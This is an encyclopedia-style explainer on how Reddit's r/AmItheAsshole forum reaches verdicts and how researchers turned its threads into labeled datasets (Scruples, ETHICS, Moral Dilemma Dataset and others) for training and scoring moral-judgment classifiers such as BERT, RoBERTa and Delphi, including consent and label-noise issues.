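# Verdicts from Reddit's r/AmItheAsshole as Labels for Moral Judgment

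## How r/AmItheAsshole reaches a verdict

r/AmItheAsshole, usually shortened to AITA, is a forum on the social media site Reddit. People go there to describe a conflict they were part of, and strangers tell them who was in the wrong. After a waiting period a program attaches one verdict to the story. Researchers have collected these stories and verdicts by the hundred thousand. They use them to study everyday moral disagreement, to train language models (programs that learn from large bodies of text to write and classify text) to make moral judgments, and to score the judgments that such models give. Whether the verdicts suit those last two purposes depends a good deal on how the forum produces them.

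### Origins and size

Reddit consists of separate forums, called subreddits, which its users create and moderate. Marc Beaulac, a photographer, started r/AmItheAsshole in June 2013 because of a dispute over the temperature in his office. *A history of the advice genre on Reddit* (Reagle, 2025) reconstructs the episode from an interview and the first post. Beaulac had to wear a suit to work. A colleague came in dressed for the beach and said the office was too cold. He told her to put on a sweater and left the air conditioning running. He tried several times to ask about the dispute on r/AskReddit, the site's large general question forum, but could not get the question past its rules, so he started his own subreddit.

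He tells the story a little differently in *What's fueling the rise of AITA*, a public radio piece from WHYY. There he wanted an outside opinion before he said anything to his colleagues, but in the first post he has already said it. The one person who replied to that post thought he was right. The discrepancy is minor but typical of the material, since every story on the forum comes from someone involved in it.

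Another subreddit, r/amiwrong, had offered much the same service since April 2011. Beaulac told Reagle that his own subreddit overtook it because it had a more interesting name, he often mentioned it in popular threads elsewhere on Reddit, and its voting, ranks and puns keep the tone light. Growth was slow at first, then fast. Six years after the subreddit was founded, WHYY reported almost 2 million subscribers and more than 700 posts a day. Reagle gives a figure of 15.5 million members for 2024, and by August 2026 the forum had 24.5 million, whom it calls "potential assholes", as Nautilus reports.

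The subreddit's membership count overstates participation. It includes everyone who subscribes, and Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* that the people who post or comment are typically a smaller group. The moderators' figure of 2.8 million weekly visitors, cited by Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, is a better measure of current traffic.

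### From post to official verdict

The person who submits a conflict to the forum, called the poster, is a party to it and tells the story. The title must begin with "AITA" or with "WIBTA" ("Would I be the asshole?", for something the poster has not done yet). Nguyen and colleagues reproduce an example in which the poster asked whether she would be the asshole if she told no one about her marriage. She had married a few months earlier, after three years with her partner. Her husband is black and her family is racist, and she did not want to face their reaction on one of her rare, short visits home. Her husband expected her to tell them anyway.

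Her account had to satisfy several rules. The conflict must be non-violent, and the poster should present both sides. Reagle, who recorded the rules in 2024, quotes one that describes the forum as "NOT an advice sub." It exists for arbitration, and moderators remove posts that ask for advice. They also ban stories about romance, sex, health, revenge and violence, and delete posts they find untruthful, according to *The blame game* (2023). *Don't Downvote A$$$$$$s!!* (2021) gives the first rule as "Be civil." Posters also may not argue against their judgment. Beaulac told MEL Magazine that he wrote that rule and then broke it himself while posting under a pseudonym. The resulting posts are fairly long, with an average of 381 words in *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (Botzer, Gu and Weninger, 2021).

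Readers who want to judge the case then reply directly to the post with one of five verdict codes and their reasons.

| Code | Stands for | Who is at fault |
|---|---|---|
| YTA | You're the asshole | The poster |
| NTA | Not the asshole | The other party |
| ESH | Everyone sucks here | Everyone involved |
| NAH | No assholes here | No one |
| INFO | Not enough info | Open, until the poster supplies missing details |

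On WIBTA posts, commenters can write YWBTA and YWNBTA for YTA and NTA.

Researchers define NTA in slightly different ways. Nguyen and colleagues define it only as "the OP is not at fault" (OP is Reddit's term for the poster). The instructions to language models in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) add that the other party is to blame. The fuller definition makes better sense of the scheme, because otherwise NTA would cover everything that NAH covers. In the marriage thread, one commenter answered NTA, said the husband was not at fault either, and blamed the racist family. Another answered YTA, reasoning that although the poster knew her family better than her husband did, keeping quiet would be pretty bad if he expected her to mention him and she was at all close to them. A third person replied in agreement with the YTA comment but used no code.

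A comment verdict is the code that one commenter gives in a direct reply. Goglia, Vega and Gandelli (2025), in *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations*, collected 6,366 threads with about 6.4 million comments and found that roughly half of the comments had no code. A small percentage had a misspelled code or more than one, and the forum's software ignores those.

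Meanwhile readers vote on the comments. A comment's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes. Eighteen hours after the post goes up, a bot (an automated account) finds the highest-scoring comment and attaches that comment's code to the post as a visible tag, which Reddit calls a flair. This tag is the official verdict. For the marriage post it was YTA. People can still comment after that, but the bot calculates the verdict only once, so later comments don't change it.

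The eighteen hours are well attested. Nguyen and colleagues take the figure from the forum's own list of frequently asked questions, Reagle cites a 2022 version of the same list, and Goglia and colleagues repeat it in 2025. There is less agreement on how the bot chooses. Nguyen and colleagues, *The blame game* and WHYY all describe a single winning comment. Goglia and colleagues instead have the bot add up the upvotes of all comments that share a code and pick the code with the largest total. The single-comment version is probably right. It has more support, part of it from people who worked from the forum's documentation, and it fits the forum's system of ranks, in which the author of the top-voted direct reply earns a point. (One point makes a "Partassipant", 1,500 a "Galasstic Overlord".)

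The bot's operator shared some of its records, covering November 2022 to early April 2023, with Reagle, whose website summarizes them on a page headed *amitheasshole flairs*. NTA made up 72% of the official verdicts, YTA 16%, NAH 5%, ESH 4% and INFO 2%. Posts drew an average of 140 comments, and the top comment appeared an average of 14.5 minutes after the post. It therefore had nearly the whole eighteen hours to gather votes. Early votes and comments can also sway later ones in the same direction, an effect known as herding.

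### Three quantities in one thread

Besides the official verdict, a thread contains the code of the top comment, the count of comment verdicts, and the votes on each comment. Researchers have used different parts of this information, and these can indicate different verdicts.

In an invented thread, 100 direct replies carry a code: 50 NTA, 40 YTA, 5 ESH and 5 NAH. The highest-scoring comment is a sharp, funny YTA with 900 points, so the official verdict is YTA. The other YTA comments total 300 points, while the NTA comments total 1,500, though none has more than 800. Because NTA has both more commenters and more total points than YTA, the thread would end as NTA under the procedure that Goglia and colleagues describe.

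The share of comment verdicts that each code receives is the post's verdict distribution: here 50% NTA, 40% YTA, 5% ESH and 5% NAH. Researchers often reduce the codes to two sides. Botzer, Nguyen, Chen and their colleagues all put YTA with ESH (the poster is at fault) and NTA with NAH (the poster is not), and leave INFO out. The consensus level is then the share of comment verdicts on the larger side:

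consensus level = max(YTA + ESH, NTA + NAH) / (YTA + ESH + NTA + NAH)

The share on the larger side runs from 0.5 for an even split to 1.0 for unanimity, and in the invented thread it is 55/100, or 0.55. Chen and colleagues report the share on the smaller side, which they call "controversy". Reducing the verdicts to two sides discards the part of an ESH judgment that blames the other party.

The official verdict doesn't show how much voters agreed. A post that split its readers 55 to 45 can get the same tag as one on which everyone agreed. A separate subreddit, r/AITAFiltered, collects the divided cases. A bot fills it with AITA threads in which no verdict received more than 70% of the votes.

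Votes are harder to interpret than codes. According to Goglia and colleagues, the guidelines ask readers to upvote comments whose code they think is correct, and to keep downvotes for spam, harassment and off-topic remarks. Botzer and colleagues describe readers as downvoting judgments they disagree with, so readers may well not follow the guidelines. They also caution that votes "do not explicitly denote moral valence", since an upvote or downvote doesn't state that the poster behaved well or badly. Comments in their data average 57 words, and a vote applies to the whole comment, so a reader might upvote one for a joke, a useful piece of information or a kind tone. Some surely do, since the forum's founder credits its success partly to puns. The 900 points in the invented thread show that upvotes outnumbered downvotes by 900, but not how many of those voters would have typed YTA themselves.

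### Why researchers wanted the material

Much experimental work on moral judgment relies on cases like the trolley problem, in which one person must die to save five others. Nguyen and colleagues object that such situations are stark and unfamiliar, and that people respond to them in surveys and laboratories, where their sense of what the experimenter believes may influence their answers. The dilemmas also come already framed, although framing a moral problem is often a large part of the difficulty. Nguyen and colleagues note that few people will ever allocate a kidney, but nearly everyone has to deal with awkward in-laws at a wedding or a quarrel over the workplace fridge. AITA supplies everyday conflicts like these, told by someone involved and addressed to peers. Botzer and colleagues add that anonymity makes posters and commenters franker.

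AITA also had a practical advantage, since volunteers had already judged its stories. Training a program to classify moral judgments takes many labeled examples, and paying people to read and judge long stories is expensive. Botzer and colleagues took posts from January 2017 to August 2019 with at least 50 comments each, which gave them 7,500 posts and 1,260,818 comment verdicts. Commenters had typed codes for their verdicts, so nobody had to guess them from the wording.

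### Ground truth, and two kinds of claim

Once a verdict enters a dataset, it usually serves as ground truth, the answer that researchers treat as correct when they train or score a model. If the dataset lists the marriage post as YTA and a model answers NTA, the answer counts as an error, however good the model's reasons. "Ground truth" is a technical term and doesn't commit anyone to a view about morality. Goglia and colleagues treat the comments as the ground truth of "what people voted for", which is hard to dispute and a much weaker claim than that the voters were right.

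One of those claims is descriptive and the other is normative. A descriptive claim here is about what some group judges to be wrong, while a normative claim is about what is wrong. Beaulac's favorite example for MEL Magazine was a man who took a five-foot sandwich to a party to share and ate the whole thing himself. (WHYY reports that he ate four feet of a six-foot sandwich.) Commenters judged him harshly. "Most commenters thought he behaved badly" is a descriptive claim, which anyone can check by counting codes. "He behaved badly" is a normative claim. A person could accept the count and still defend him on the grounds that he had paid for the sandwich, nobody had particularly asked him to bring it, and nobody stopped him. Answering that defense takes a moral argument, perhaps about what a guest owes the others once he has put food on the table. Another thousand YTA comments would make the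 descriptive claim more secure, but counting them can't settle whether they add any support to the normative one.

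## Datasets built from the forum's threads

Each item in a dataset for training or scoring a model has a text and a label. Researchers take the label from different parts of a thread, so the same thread can be labeled YTA in one dataset and NTA in another, and be left out of a third.

### How Scruples turns a thread into an item

For *SCRUPLES*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021) needed real situations with judgments attached, because they wanted programs that predict how a community will judge someone's conduct. They argue that fiction and nonfiction probably misrepresent the situations people run into, and that text paid workers write to order often contains habits of wording that a model can learn instead of the task. So they used forum posts from November 2018 to April 2019.

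Lourie and colleagues began with Pushshift, an independent archive of Reddit's posts and comments. They then used simple rules to remove posts and comments that were deleted, too short or written by a moderator. To check the rules, they reviewed 625 posts and 625 comments by hand and judged that 56.2% of these posts and 20.5% of the comments should be removed. The rules sorted 99% of the posts and 95% of the comments correctly.

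Posts with the tag AITA in their titles become "historical" items, those with WIBTA become "hypothetical" items, and posts about the forum itself are excluded. A program turns the rest of the title into a short action phrase, such as "not offering to pick up my friend", and this worked for 94.4% of the stories.

Posters can edit the body of a post after the judgments come in. Some add a line conceding that they were wrong, and a model trained on that version could get the verdict from the added line. Lourie and colleagues avoided this by using the original text, which a bot saves in a comment on each post, and they discarded posts for which they couldn't find a saved copy. O'Brien tried to remove such giveaways from the dataset described in *AITA for making this?*, but "edit" was still among the five words most informative about the verdict.

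Lourie and colleagues based each label only on direct replies to the post, to make the judgments more relevant and more independent of one another, although someone who replies directly can still read the other comments first. A program searched each reply for the five codes and their variants, applied further rules where it found more than one, and added up the results. The code with the most comments became the item's label, and the dataset also kept the full tally. The labels don't take into account readers' votes or the official verdict.

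In one Scruples item, the poster told an insurance salesperson at the door, "Sorry, not interested," and closed it before the salesperson could speak. A friend thought this was rude. All seven comment verdicts were NTA, which Scruples translates as "other", meaning that the salesperson was in the wrong. All seven commenters may have meant that, but some may have meant only that the poster did nothing bad, which strictly calls for NAH.

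The table gives each code's share of the judgments in the 2,500 stories set aside for development. It also shows how well the program recognized the codes in the comments that Lourie and colleagues checked by hand. Precision is the proportion of the program's labels for a code that were correct. Recall is the proportion of comments giving that code that the program found.

| Code | Share of judgments | Precision | Recall |
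|---|---|---|---|
| NTA | 54.4% | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| YTA | 29.8% | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| NAH | 8.9% | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| ESH | 4.8% | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| INFO | 2.1% | 0.93 | 0.78 |

These error rates skew the tallies slightly against the poster, though probably not enough to change many labels. The program counts about 100 YTA verdicts for every 100 that exist, because its misses and false alarms cancel out, but it counts only about 95 of every 100 for NTA and 86 for NAH. The figures for the rarer codes are rough, since few of the 625 comments can have used them.

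The shares are percentages of individual judgments, so threads with more judgments count for more. Nguyen and colleagues found that posts with a YTA verdict draw an average of 108 comments, compared with 79 for posts with an NTA verdict, so YTA will make up a larger share of judgments than of posts. This may partly explain why NTA has only 54.4% here but 72% in the bot's records of official verdicts, which also come from a later period.

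The finished collection has 32,766 stories, which Lourie and colleagues call anecdotes, and 626,714 judgments. The median story has eight judgments, but some threads have thousands, which raises the average to 19. Eight judgments give only a rough measure of how divided people are. If the community were evenly split on a story and eight members commented independently, the tally would be 6 to 2 or more lopsided about 29% of the time.

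Lourie and colleagues estimate how much this noise limits scores on Scruples. They consider an ideal predictor that is given the proportion of the community that would choose each code for each story, but not which members happened to comment. They estimate that even this predictor would reach an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, here averaged over the five codes) of only about 0.71 out of 1 on their test stories. A model could therefore predict the community's opinion perfectly and still fall short of a perfect score on Scruples.

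### Other choices of label

O'Brien's simpler dataset covers the forum from its beginnings to January 1, 2020. It uses the official verdict as the label and includes no comments. She collected post identifiers and scores from Pushshift, then fetched the posts from Reddit. Keeping only posts with a score of at least 3 cut about 355,000 posts to 111,000. She then removed posts whose text was blank or redacted, which she calls "surprisingly common", and posts with one-off joke verdicts such as "the pizza is the asshole". About 63,000 posts remained. For her own analysis, she merged the verdict codes into the usual two classes.

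Nguyen and colleagues also use the official verdict. Their download from Pushshift covers June 2013 to April 2020 and contains 148,691 posts with 18.5 million comments. For the 946 posts with no valid tag, they tried to reconstruct the verdict from the highest-scoring comment, but 920 still had none. They then kept only posts with at least 50 words, 10 comments, one vote and one verdict, which left 108,307. The 102,998 posts from 2019 or earlier form the training set, from which they derived their list of topics, and the other 5,309 are for testing the list.

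O'Brien found more than twice as many posts as Lourie and colleagues, even though the period was slightly shorter. Neither source explains the difference. Removed posts could account for much of it, since Lourie and colleagues rejected over half of the raw posts they sampled.

In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) wanted only clear cases for ETHICS, their benchmark (a standard test for comparing models). It has more than 130,000 examples in five parts. In the part on commonsense morality, models judge whether a narrator clearly should not have done what he or she describes. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote roughly 10,000 of these scenarios, each a sentence or two long. Another 11,000 or so come from the forum and run from one to six paragraphs. Hendrycks and colleagues report a single commonsense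 score that combines the two kinds.

Hendrycks and colleagues included a forum post only if it had at least 100 votes, with at least 95% of them for the same judgment. To count votes, they totaled the upvotes for each judgment across all comments that clearly judged the poster, and treated a negative total as zero. A post can therefore reach 100 votes with a handful of comments. They also removed highly sexual or political posts and kept edited posts out of the test sets. Finally, they discarded further posts to balance the labels "wrong" and "not wrong", which are far from balanced on the forum because most posters get a favorable verdict.

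Five other workers relabeled each short scenario, and Hendrycks and colleagues kept it only if at least four agreed. For the long posts, the forum's votes replaced this check. The researchers also set aside, without labels, about 1,000 long posts on which the votes split between 40 and 60 percent, to test whether models can tell contested cases from clear ones.

The 95% rule produces labels that few forum members would dispute, but it excludes the cases people find difficult. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) keep the disagreement in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*. For their Moral Dilemma Dataset, they collected 22,451 posts from July to December 2024, with 684,360 direct replies. They kept only the comments that gave a verdict of NTA or YTA and recorded the share of each verdict for every post. They report that these two codes make up 98.6% of all judgments, but they also give the shares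 as 63% and 27%, which add up to 90%. The lower total is more believable, since the other three codes account for nearly 16% of judgments in Scruples.

Language models are trained on large amounts of Reddit text, so a model might recognize a post from the forum and imitate the forum's manner instead of judging the case. To reduce this risk, Russo and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to retell each story without the forum's phrases and format. They then used the same model to check three times whether each retelling seemed to come from r/AmItheAsshole, and kept only the 7.2% of stories that it never flagged. The final dataset has 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 judgments, an average of 32 per dilemma.

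The low pass rate suggests that these stories are recognizable even after rewriting. It also makes the posts that passed an unusual sample, since they least resemble the rest of the forum. Another model might still recognize some of them. The commenters judged the original post but the model under test reads the retelling, so their verdicts may differ because the retelling left something out. Russo and colleagues also rename NTA "acceptable" and YTA "unacceptable". But a tactless remark at dinner can earn a YTA, and many people would reserve "unacceptable" for something worse.

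The smallest collection is MoralMoments, which Chen and colleagues built for an experiment on how people respond to others' opinions. It contains 135 posts with 54,827 comment verdicts, about 400 per post on average and at least 50 for each. A language model also classified each comment as certain or uncertain, which none of the other datasets records. The posts cover 32 of the 47 topics that Nguyen and colleagues had identified. Chen and colleagues deliberately included many posts that divided commenters, the kind that the 95% rule removes from ETHICS, so results on one dataset may be a poor guide to results on the other.

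### One thread, several labels

Suppose a thread has 40 direct replies with a code: 16 NTA, 12 YTA, 6 ESH, 4 NAH and 2 INFO. The official verdict is YTA because the highest-scoring comment has that code, even though NTA is the most common. If YTA is grouped with ESH and NTA with NAH, and INFO is dropped, the count is 20 to 18 in the poster's favor, a consensus level of 0.53. If only NTA and YTA are counted, 16 of 28 replies, or 57%, favor the poster.

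ETHICS uses upvotes. Suppose the thread's top comment, a YTA, has 600 points, and the other YTA comments have 60 in total, the ESH comments 50, the NTA comments 500 and the NAH comments 40. Counting ESH as "wrong" and NAH as "not wrong" gives 710 votes against the poster and 540 for. The majority is again 57%, this time against the poster, so ETHICS discards the post under its 95% rule.

| Dataset | Items | Source of the label | What the thread becomes |
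|---|---|---|---|
| Scruples, anecdotes | 32,766 | Most common code in direct replies | NTA, with the full tally |
| O'Brien | about 63,000 | Official verdict | YTA |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 102,998 for training | Official verdict | YTA |
| ETHICS, long items | about 11,000 | Upvotes, with 95% agreement | Left out |
| Moral Dilemma Dataset | 1,618 | Shares of NTA and YTA comments | 57% "acceptable" |
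| MoralMoments | 135 | Two-way split of at least 50 verdicts | Left out as too small |

(The table assumes that the post passes each dataset's other filters, including the recognition test of Russo and colleagues.)

The official verdict and the tally measure different things, and either can be the right choice, depending on the purpose. But a model that answers NTA to this post is correct on Scruples and wrong on O'Brien's data, so anyone comparing two accuracy figures for "the AITA task" has to check which label each one used.

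The example also shows a weakness in the ETHICS filter. If the top comment had 12,000 points instead of 600 and nothing else changed, almost 96% of the votes would be against the poster. The post would then enter the benchmark as a clear case of wrongdoing, although 20 of the 38 people who took a side in writing supported the poster. Such a score is far-fetched in a thread of 40 comments, but less so in one with several thousand. Upvotes may represent many more people than comments do, which is a good reason to use them. But they also accumulate on whatever readers see first, and one reader can upvote any number of comments, so 95% of the upvotes does not mean that 95% of the people agree.

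### Situations from the forum, judgments from crowdworkers

All the datasets described so far use the forum's judgments in some form. Several others take only the situations from the forum and pay crowdworkers to judge them. The two kinds are easy to confuse because Scruples contains both.

The second part of Scruples, the Dilemmas, consists of 10,000 pairs of action phrases taken from post titles. In one pair, the first action is telling a mother and grandmother to try to keep their toddler quiet in the library, and the second is putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. Five Mechanical Turk workers judged which was less ethical, and all five chose the first. Lourie and colleagues paired the actions at random, so the two are usually unrelated. The workers did not see the story behind each phrase or the forum's verdict on it.

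*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) collected 104,000 one-line situations. About 30,000 are thread titles from the forum, taken from the Scruples data. The rest come from r/confessions (another subreddit), the Dear Abby advice column and a collection of short everyday stories. Workers read each line and wrote one to five rules of thumb that it brought to mind, as if explaining good behavior to a five-year-old. They produced 292,000 rules, which workers also labeled on 12 attributes, such as how many people would agree and whether the act is legal.

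One of the titles is about wanting to uninvite a friend from a wedding for "shit-talking our marriage". One rule for it is that whoever pays for a celebration may invite whomever they like, and another is that withdrawing an invitation is tacky. These rules conflict, and the dataset doesn't indicate which should take priority. Forbes and colleagues also state that they used none of the forum's own judgments.

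Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues (2020) built *Moral Stories* from rules in Social Chemistry 101, leaving out controversial ones. The forum contributed at most the post titles that had inspired some of those rules. Workers used each rule as a writing prompt, inventing a situation, a goal, one way of reaching the goal that respects the rule and one that breaks it, and a consequence for each. Validation reduced about 14,000 stories to 12,000.

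Invented stories have the drawback that Lourie and colleagues feared. The workers who wrote them tended to give good actions happy consequences and bad actions unhappy ones, and a classifier given the consequence could identify the moral action about 99% of the time, apparently from the consequence's tone.

These datasets matter partly because of Delphi, a system from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. It takes a short description of an act and returns a judgment, rating "helping a friend" as good and "helping a friend spread fake news" as bad. Its public demo received more than four million queries. Delphi's training data include situations from the forum but not the forum's verdicts. This qualifies both the press reports that Delphi had learned from the forum and the statement by Nguyen and colleagues that its training data include "parts of AITA".

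Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained Delphi on what they call the Commonsense Norm Bank, 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments compiled from five existing datasets. Four of the five are ETHICS, Scruples, Social Chemistry 101 and Moral Stories. On that list, forum votes serve as labels in two places, the long items of ETHICS and the anecdotes of Scruples. According to *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), a study of Delphi's moral principles, Delphi's training used only short scenarios from ETHICS, and from Scruples it used the part that compares two actions. Both have labels from crowdworkers, as do the other two datasets. (What the language model underneath Delphi had picked up from the web beforehand is a separate matter.)

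*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a critique of Delphi, describes the sources and judges of these datasets mostly accurately. It says that Scruples, Social Chemistry 101 and Moral Stories consist wholly or substantially of forum material. This overstates the forum's share of the last two, because forum titles make up less than a third of the situations in Social Chemistry 101, and workers wrote Moral Stories from scratch. The paper correctly identifies the judges as Mechanical Turk workers and notes that, where the datasets give demographic details, these workers are overwhelmingly white and living in the United States.

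Evidence that the forum's voters are biased is therefore not evidence that Delphi's labels are. But the workers who made those labels often saw only a single line. One entire Social Chemistry situation is "Telling my friend and her family to move out." A reader of the full post would know how long the family had been staying, whether they paid rent and what they had done. The forum also determines which conflicts the workers see, and its titles keep the poster's wording, so a worker who reads that a friend was "shit-talking our marriage" is getting the poster's side of the conflict.

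### Consent and access

The crowdworkers knew that they were producing data and were paid for it. Those who wrote Moral Stories earned more than $15 an hour on average. The forum's members had written for one another. Researchers commonly treat public posts as open to study, and none of the papers above describes asking posters or commenters for permission. The people that posters write about, such as the colleague in beach clothes from the forum's first post, had even less say in whether they appeared in a dataset.

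*A Word on Machine Ethics* suggests that if a project like Delphi aims to understand human behavior, collecting judgments from paid workers lies somewhere between labeling data and research on human participants, and may need approval from an ethics board.

Anonymity gives posters limited protection. O'Brien left usernames out of her dataset but included each post's identifier, which can be used to find the original page and any username shown there. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the people who posted the long items may be identifiable because the posts are public. In the same datasheet (a standard questionnaire about a dataset's contents), they answer "No" to whether the data might be sensitive, for instance by revealing someone's race, sexual orientation or health. That answer is hard to accept for some 11,000 personal stories about families, partners and coworkers, even with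 highly sexual and political posts removed.

Russo and colleagues estimated each commenter's age, gender and political leaning so that they could prompt language models to answer as typical forum members would. They looked up which other subreddits the person had commented in and averaged existing scores for those subreddits, weighted by the number of comments. They used the estimates only to write the prompts. Still, people who posted verdicts probably didn't expect a researcher to use their other comments to estimate their politics.

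Practices that make these datasets more reliable can also preserve text that posters wanted removed. Lourie and colleagues filtered out posts that were already deleted, and O'Brien's second step, fetching the text from Reddit, had a similar effect, but neither method removes posts deleted after the download. O'Brien also keeps every past release available to let researchers repeat an analysis on the same data, so old releases will still contain posts that have since been deleted. The bot copy that Lourie and colleagues rely on keeps a poster's edits from revealing the verdict, but it also preserves names or details that the poster later chose to remove.

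Removal may also distort the data. If people who get a harsh verdict are quicker to delete their posts, a dataset of surviving posts will underrepresent harsh verdicts. None of the datasets includes a measure of this effect. Pushshift had gaps too, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that studies published before 2018 may have used incomplete data, although Pushshift's operators have since collected the missing posts.

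The threads have been harder to access since 2023, when Reddit introduced stricter terms for its data interface and cut off Pushshift, which later reopened only to Reddit's moderators. The new terms also gave developers no right to train models on users' posts without the rightsholders' permission. Lourie, O'Brien, Nguyen and their colleagues had made their copies by then. A researcher who wants to check one of these datasets against the original threads now can't simply repeat the download, and some of the threads will be gone.

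## Trained classifiers that predict the verdict

A classifier for this task takes the text of a post and returns a verdict. Researchers usually take a language model already trained on a large amount of general text and fine-tune it, which means training it further on posts with known verdicts. They then test the model on posts held back from training and check how often its answer matches the label. Most of this work dates from 2020 to 2023 and uses BERT, a language model from Google, or relatives such as RoBERTa. These models are small by today's standards, so their scores are poor evidence of how well current systems could predict verdicts. The difficulties of scoring them also apply to newer models.

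### Why the ceiling is below 100%

If 60% of the forum's members would answer NTA to a story and 40% YTA, and five of them happen to comment, YTA will get the most votes about 32% of the time. A model that correctly predicts the community's majority view, NTA, will then be marked wrong.

The ideal predictor that Lourie and colleagues imagined for Scruples knows each code's true share but not who commented. Nobody can observe the true shares, so they estimate its score with a method they call BEST (Bayesian Estimated Score Terminus). It has four steps:

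1. Treat the votes on story *i* as independent draws. If the story has Nᵢ votes and pᵢ is the list of the five codes' true shares, then the tally Yᵢ follows a multinomial distribution, Yᵢ ~ Multinomial(pᵢ, Nᵢ). This is like rolling a loaded five-sided die Nᵢ times.
2. Assume that the true shares vary from story to story according to a Dirichlet distribution, pᵢ ~ Dirichlet(α), which is a standard way to describe uncertainty about shares that add up to 1. The five numbers in α set the average shares and how much stories differ. Lourie and colleagues choose the α that makes the observed tallies most probable.
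3. Update on each story's votes. For this pair of distributions the update is simple addition: given the tally, pᵢ ~ Dirichlet(α + Yᵢ). This is the posterior distribution.
4. Draw a set of shares for every story from its posterior, use these as the ideal predictor's answers, and score them against the real labels. Repeat this thousands of times and average the scores.

The story about the insurance salesperson at the door had seven votes, all NTA. Take a flat prior, α = (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), under which every possible set of shares is equally likely beforehand. Adding the votes gives 8 for NTA and 1 for each other code, a total of 12, so the expected share of NTA is 8/12, or about 67%. Seven people in agreement are good evidence that most members would agree and weak evidence that all of them would. (The fitted prior would probably give a higher figure, because NTA is the forum's most common code.)

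The ideal predictor outputs the code with the largest share. With this posterior, that is NTA in about 98.5% of draws, so the predictor nearly always gets the salesperson's verdict right. If the seven votes had split four NTA to three YTA, NTA would have the largest share in only about 61% of draws, and stories with votes that close lower the ceiling.

Lourie and colleagues tested BEST on simulated data for which they knew the right answer. In simulations modeled on the Scruples anecdotes, its estimate of the F1 score was off by 0.6%, and with only three votes per story it was off by 3.1%. But the method assumes that commenters judge independently and that the number of votes is unrelated to the verdict, and neither is quite true of the forum. Commenters can read one another's replies, although the page puts the reply box above them, and posts with a YTA verdict draw more comments. If early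 comments sway later ones, seven matching votes are weaker evidence than seven independent judgments, and the estimated ceiling is probably too high.

### How far the models fell short

The table gives results on the Scruples test stories. Macro-F1 averages F1 across the verdict codes, counting rare ones such as INFO as much as NTA. Cross-entropy falls as a model gives more probability to the judgments people made, so lower is better.

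| Predictor | Macro-F1 | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.216 | 1.086 |
| BERT, Dirichlet-multinomial layer | 0.259 | 1.063 |
| RoBERTa | 0.305 | 1.046 |
| RoBERTa, Dirichlet-multinomial layer | 0.302 | 1.030 |
| Humans | 0.490 | not measured |
| BEST | 0.707 | 0.742 |

The best models reached less than half of the estimated ceiling for F1. Humans did much better but also fell well short of the ceiling. Lourie and colleagues consider human performance a misleadingly low target for a task like this, since people find it hard to predict how a whole community would divide.

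Cross-entropy makes the models look closer to the ceiling, but much of that is easy to get. Giving all five codes equal probability scores 1.609. Giving every story the codes' overall shares, without reading it, should score roughly 1.1, so RoBERTa gained rather little from the text. (Lourie and colleagues list 1.609 for their own predictor of this kind, which is hard to square with the shares they report.)

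The Dirichlet-multinomial layer addresses an ambiguity in ordinary classifiers, which end in a softmax layer that produces one probability per code. A probability of 0.5 for YTA can mean either that half the community would certainly say YTA or that the community would be unanimous, with even odds for and against YTA. Lourie and colleagues replaced the softmax with a layer whose outputs are the α values of a Dirichlet distribution. With two codes, outputs of 50 and 50 mean the community would split close to evenly, while outputs of 0.1 and 0.1 make near-unanimity likely, for one code or the other. Both pairs give each code an average share of 0.5, and dividing each output by their sum gives exactly the probabilities a softmax would have produced. The layer can therefore distinguish a story that divides people from one whose verdict the model can't predict.

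The new layer improved RoBERTa's cross-entropy slightly but not its F1. A separate comparison on the development stories used RoBERTa with an ordinary softmax, trained on each story's vote shares instead of its majority label. This model matched the new layer's cross-entropy of 1.027 and had a higher F1, 0.346 against 0.296. Most of the benefit seems to come from training on all the votes.

Models did far better on the other part of Scruples, in which crowdworkers picked the less ethical of two short actions. RoBERTa with the new layer scored 0.783 on this task, close to the human score of 0.804 and a ceiling of 0.846. Lourie and colleagues suggest that the long stories are hard because their narratives are complex, and that the models may have a reasonable grasp of simple ethical judgments. The short task may also be easier because it has two possible answers instead of five, and because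 random pairing often matches a trivial act with a serious one.

### Reading the story and reading the comment

Reports of accuracy near 90% on forum data often refer to a different task, predicting a commenter's verdict from the text of their comment. In *Explainable Patterns for Distinction and Prediction of Moral Judgement on Reddit*, Stagkos Efstathiadis, Paulino-Passos and Toni (2022) trained BERT to classify both posts and comments, with the usual two-way grouping of the verdict codes. They used 97,000 posts from O'Brien's repository. They also collected about 600,000 direct replies and erased the verdict codes, so the model had to infer each verdict from the rest of the comment.

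In a study by Stagkos Efstathiadis and colleagues, BERT classified 86% of comments correctly, compared with about 66% for always choosing the more common verdict. It classified only 62% of posts correctly, which is worse than always clearing the poster, since about 75% of posts had a verdict in the poster's favor. The researchers had weighted the training to keep the model from favoring the majority verdict. On a test set with equal numbers of each verdict, it also scored 62%, modestly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

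The gap isn't surprising, because a commenter has already reached a conclusion and is trying to convey it, usually in a short text. The poster describes events and leaves the conclusion to others, so a model has to infer both what happened and how strangers reacted. Those strangers also disagree, which makes the labels for posts noisier. Many posts are also longer than the 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) that BERT could process, so it sometimes had to predict the verdict without the end of the story.

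Stagkos Efstathiadis and colleagues also searched for word patterns that go with each verdict. In comments, "because" closely followed by "you" tended to signal blame. Patterns in posts were much weaker. Posts that mentioned rent mostly ended in the poster's favor, 197 to 29 in a sample of 5,000. The search also found 28 posts with a religious term closely followed by a legal one, all decided in the poster's favor. The examples given are about a "mother in law" or a "sister in law", so the pattern seems to reflect posts about in-laws rather than religion or law.

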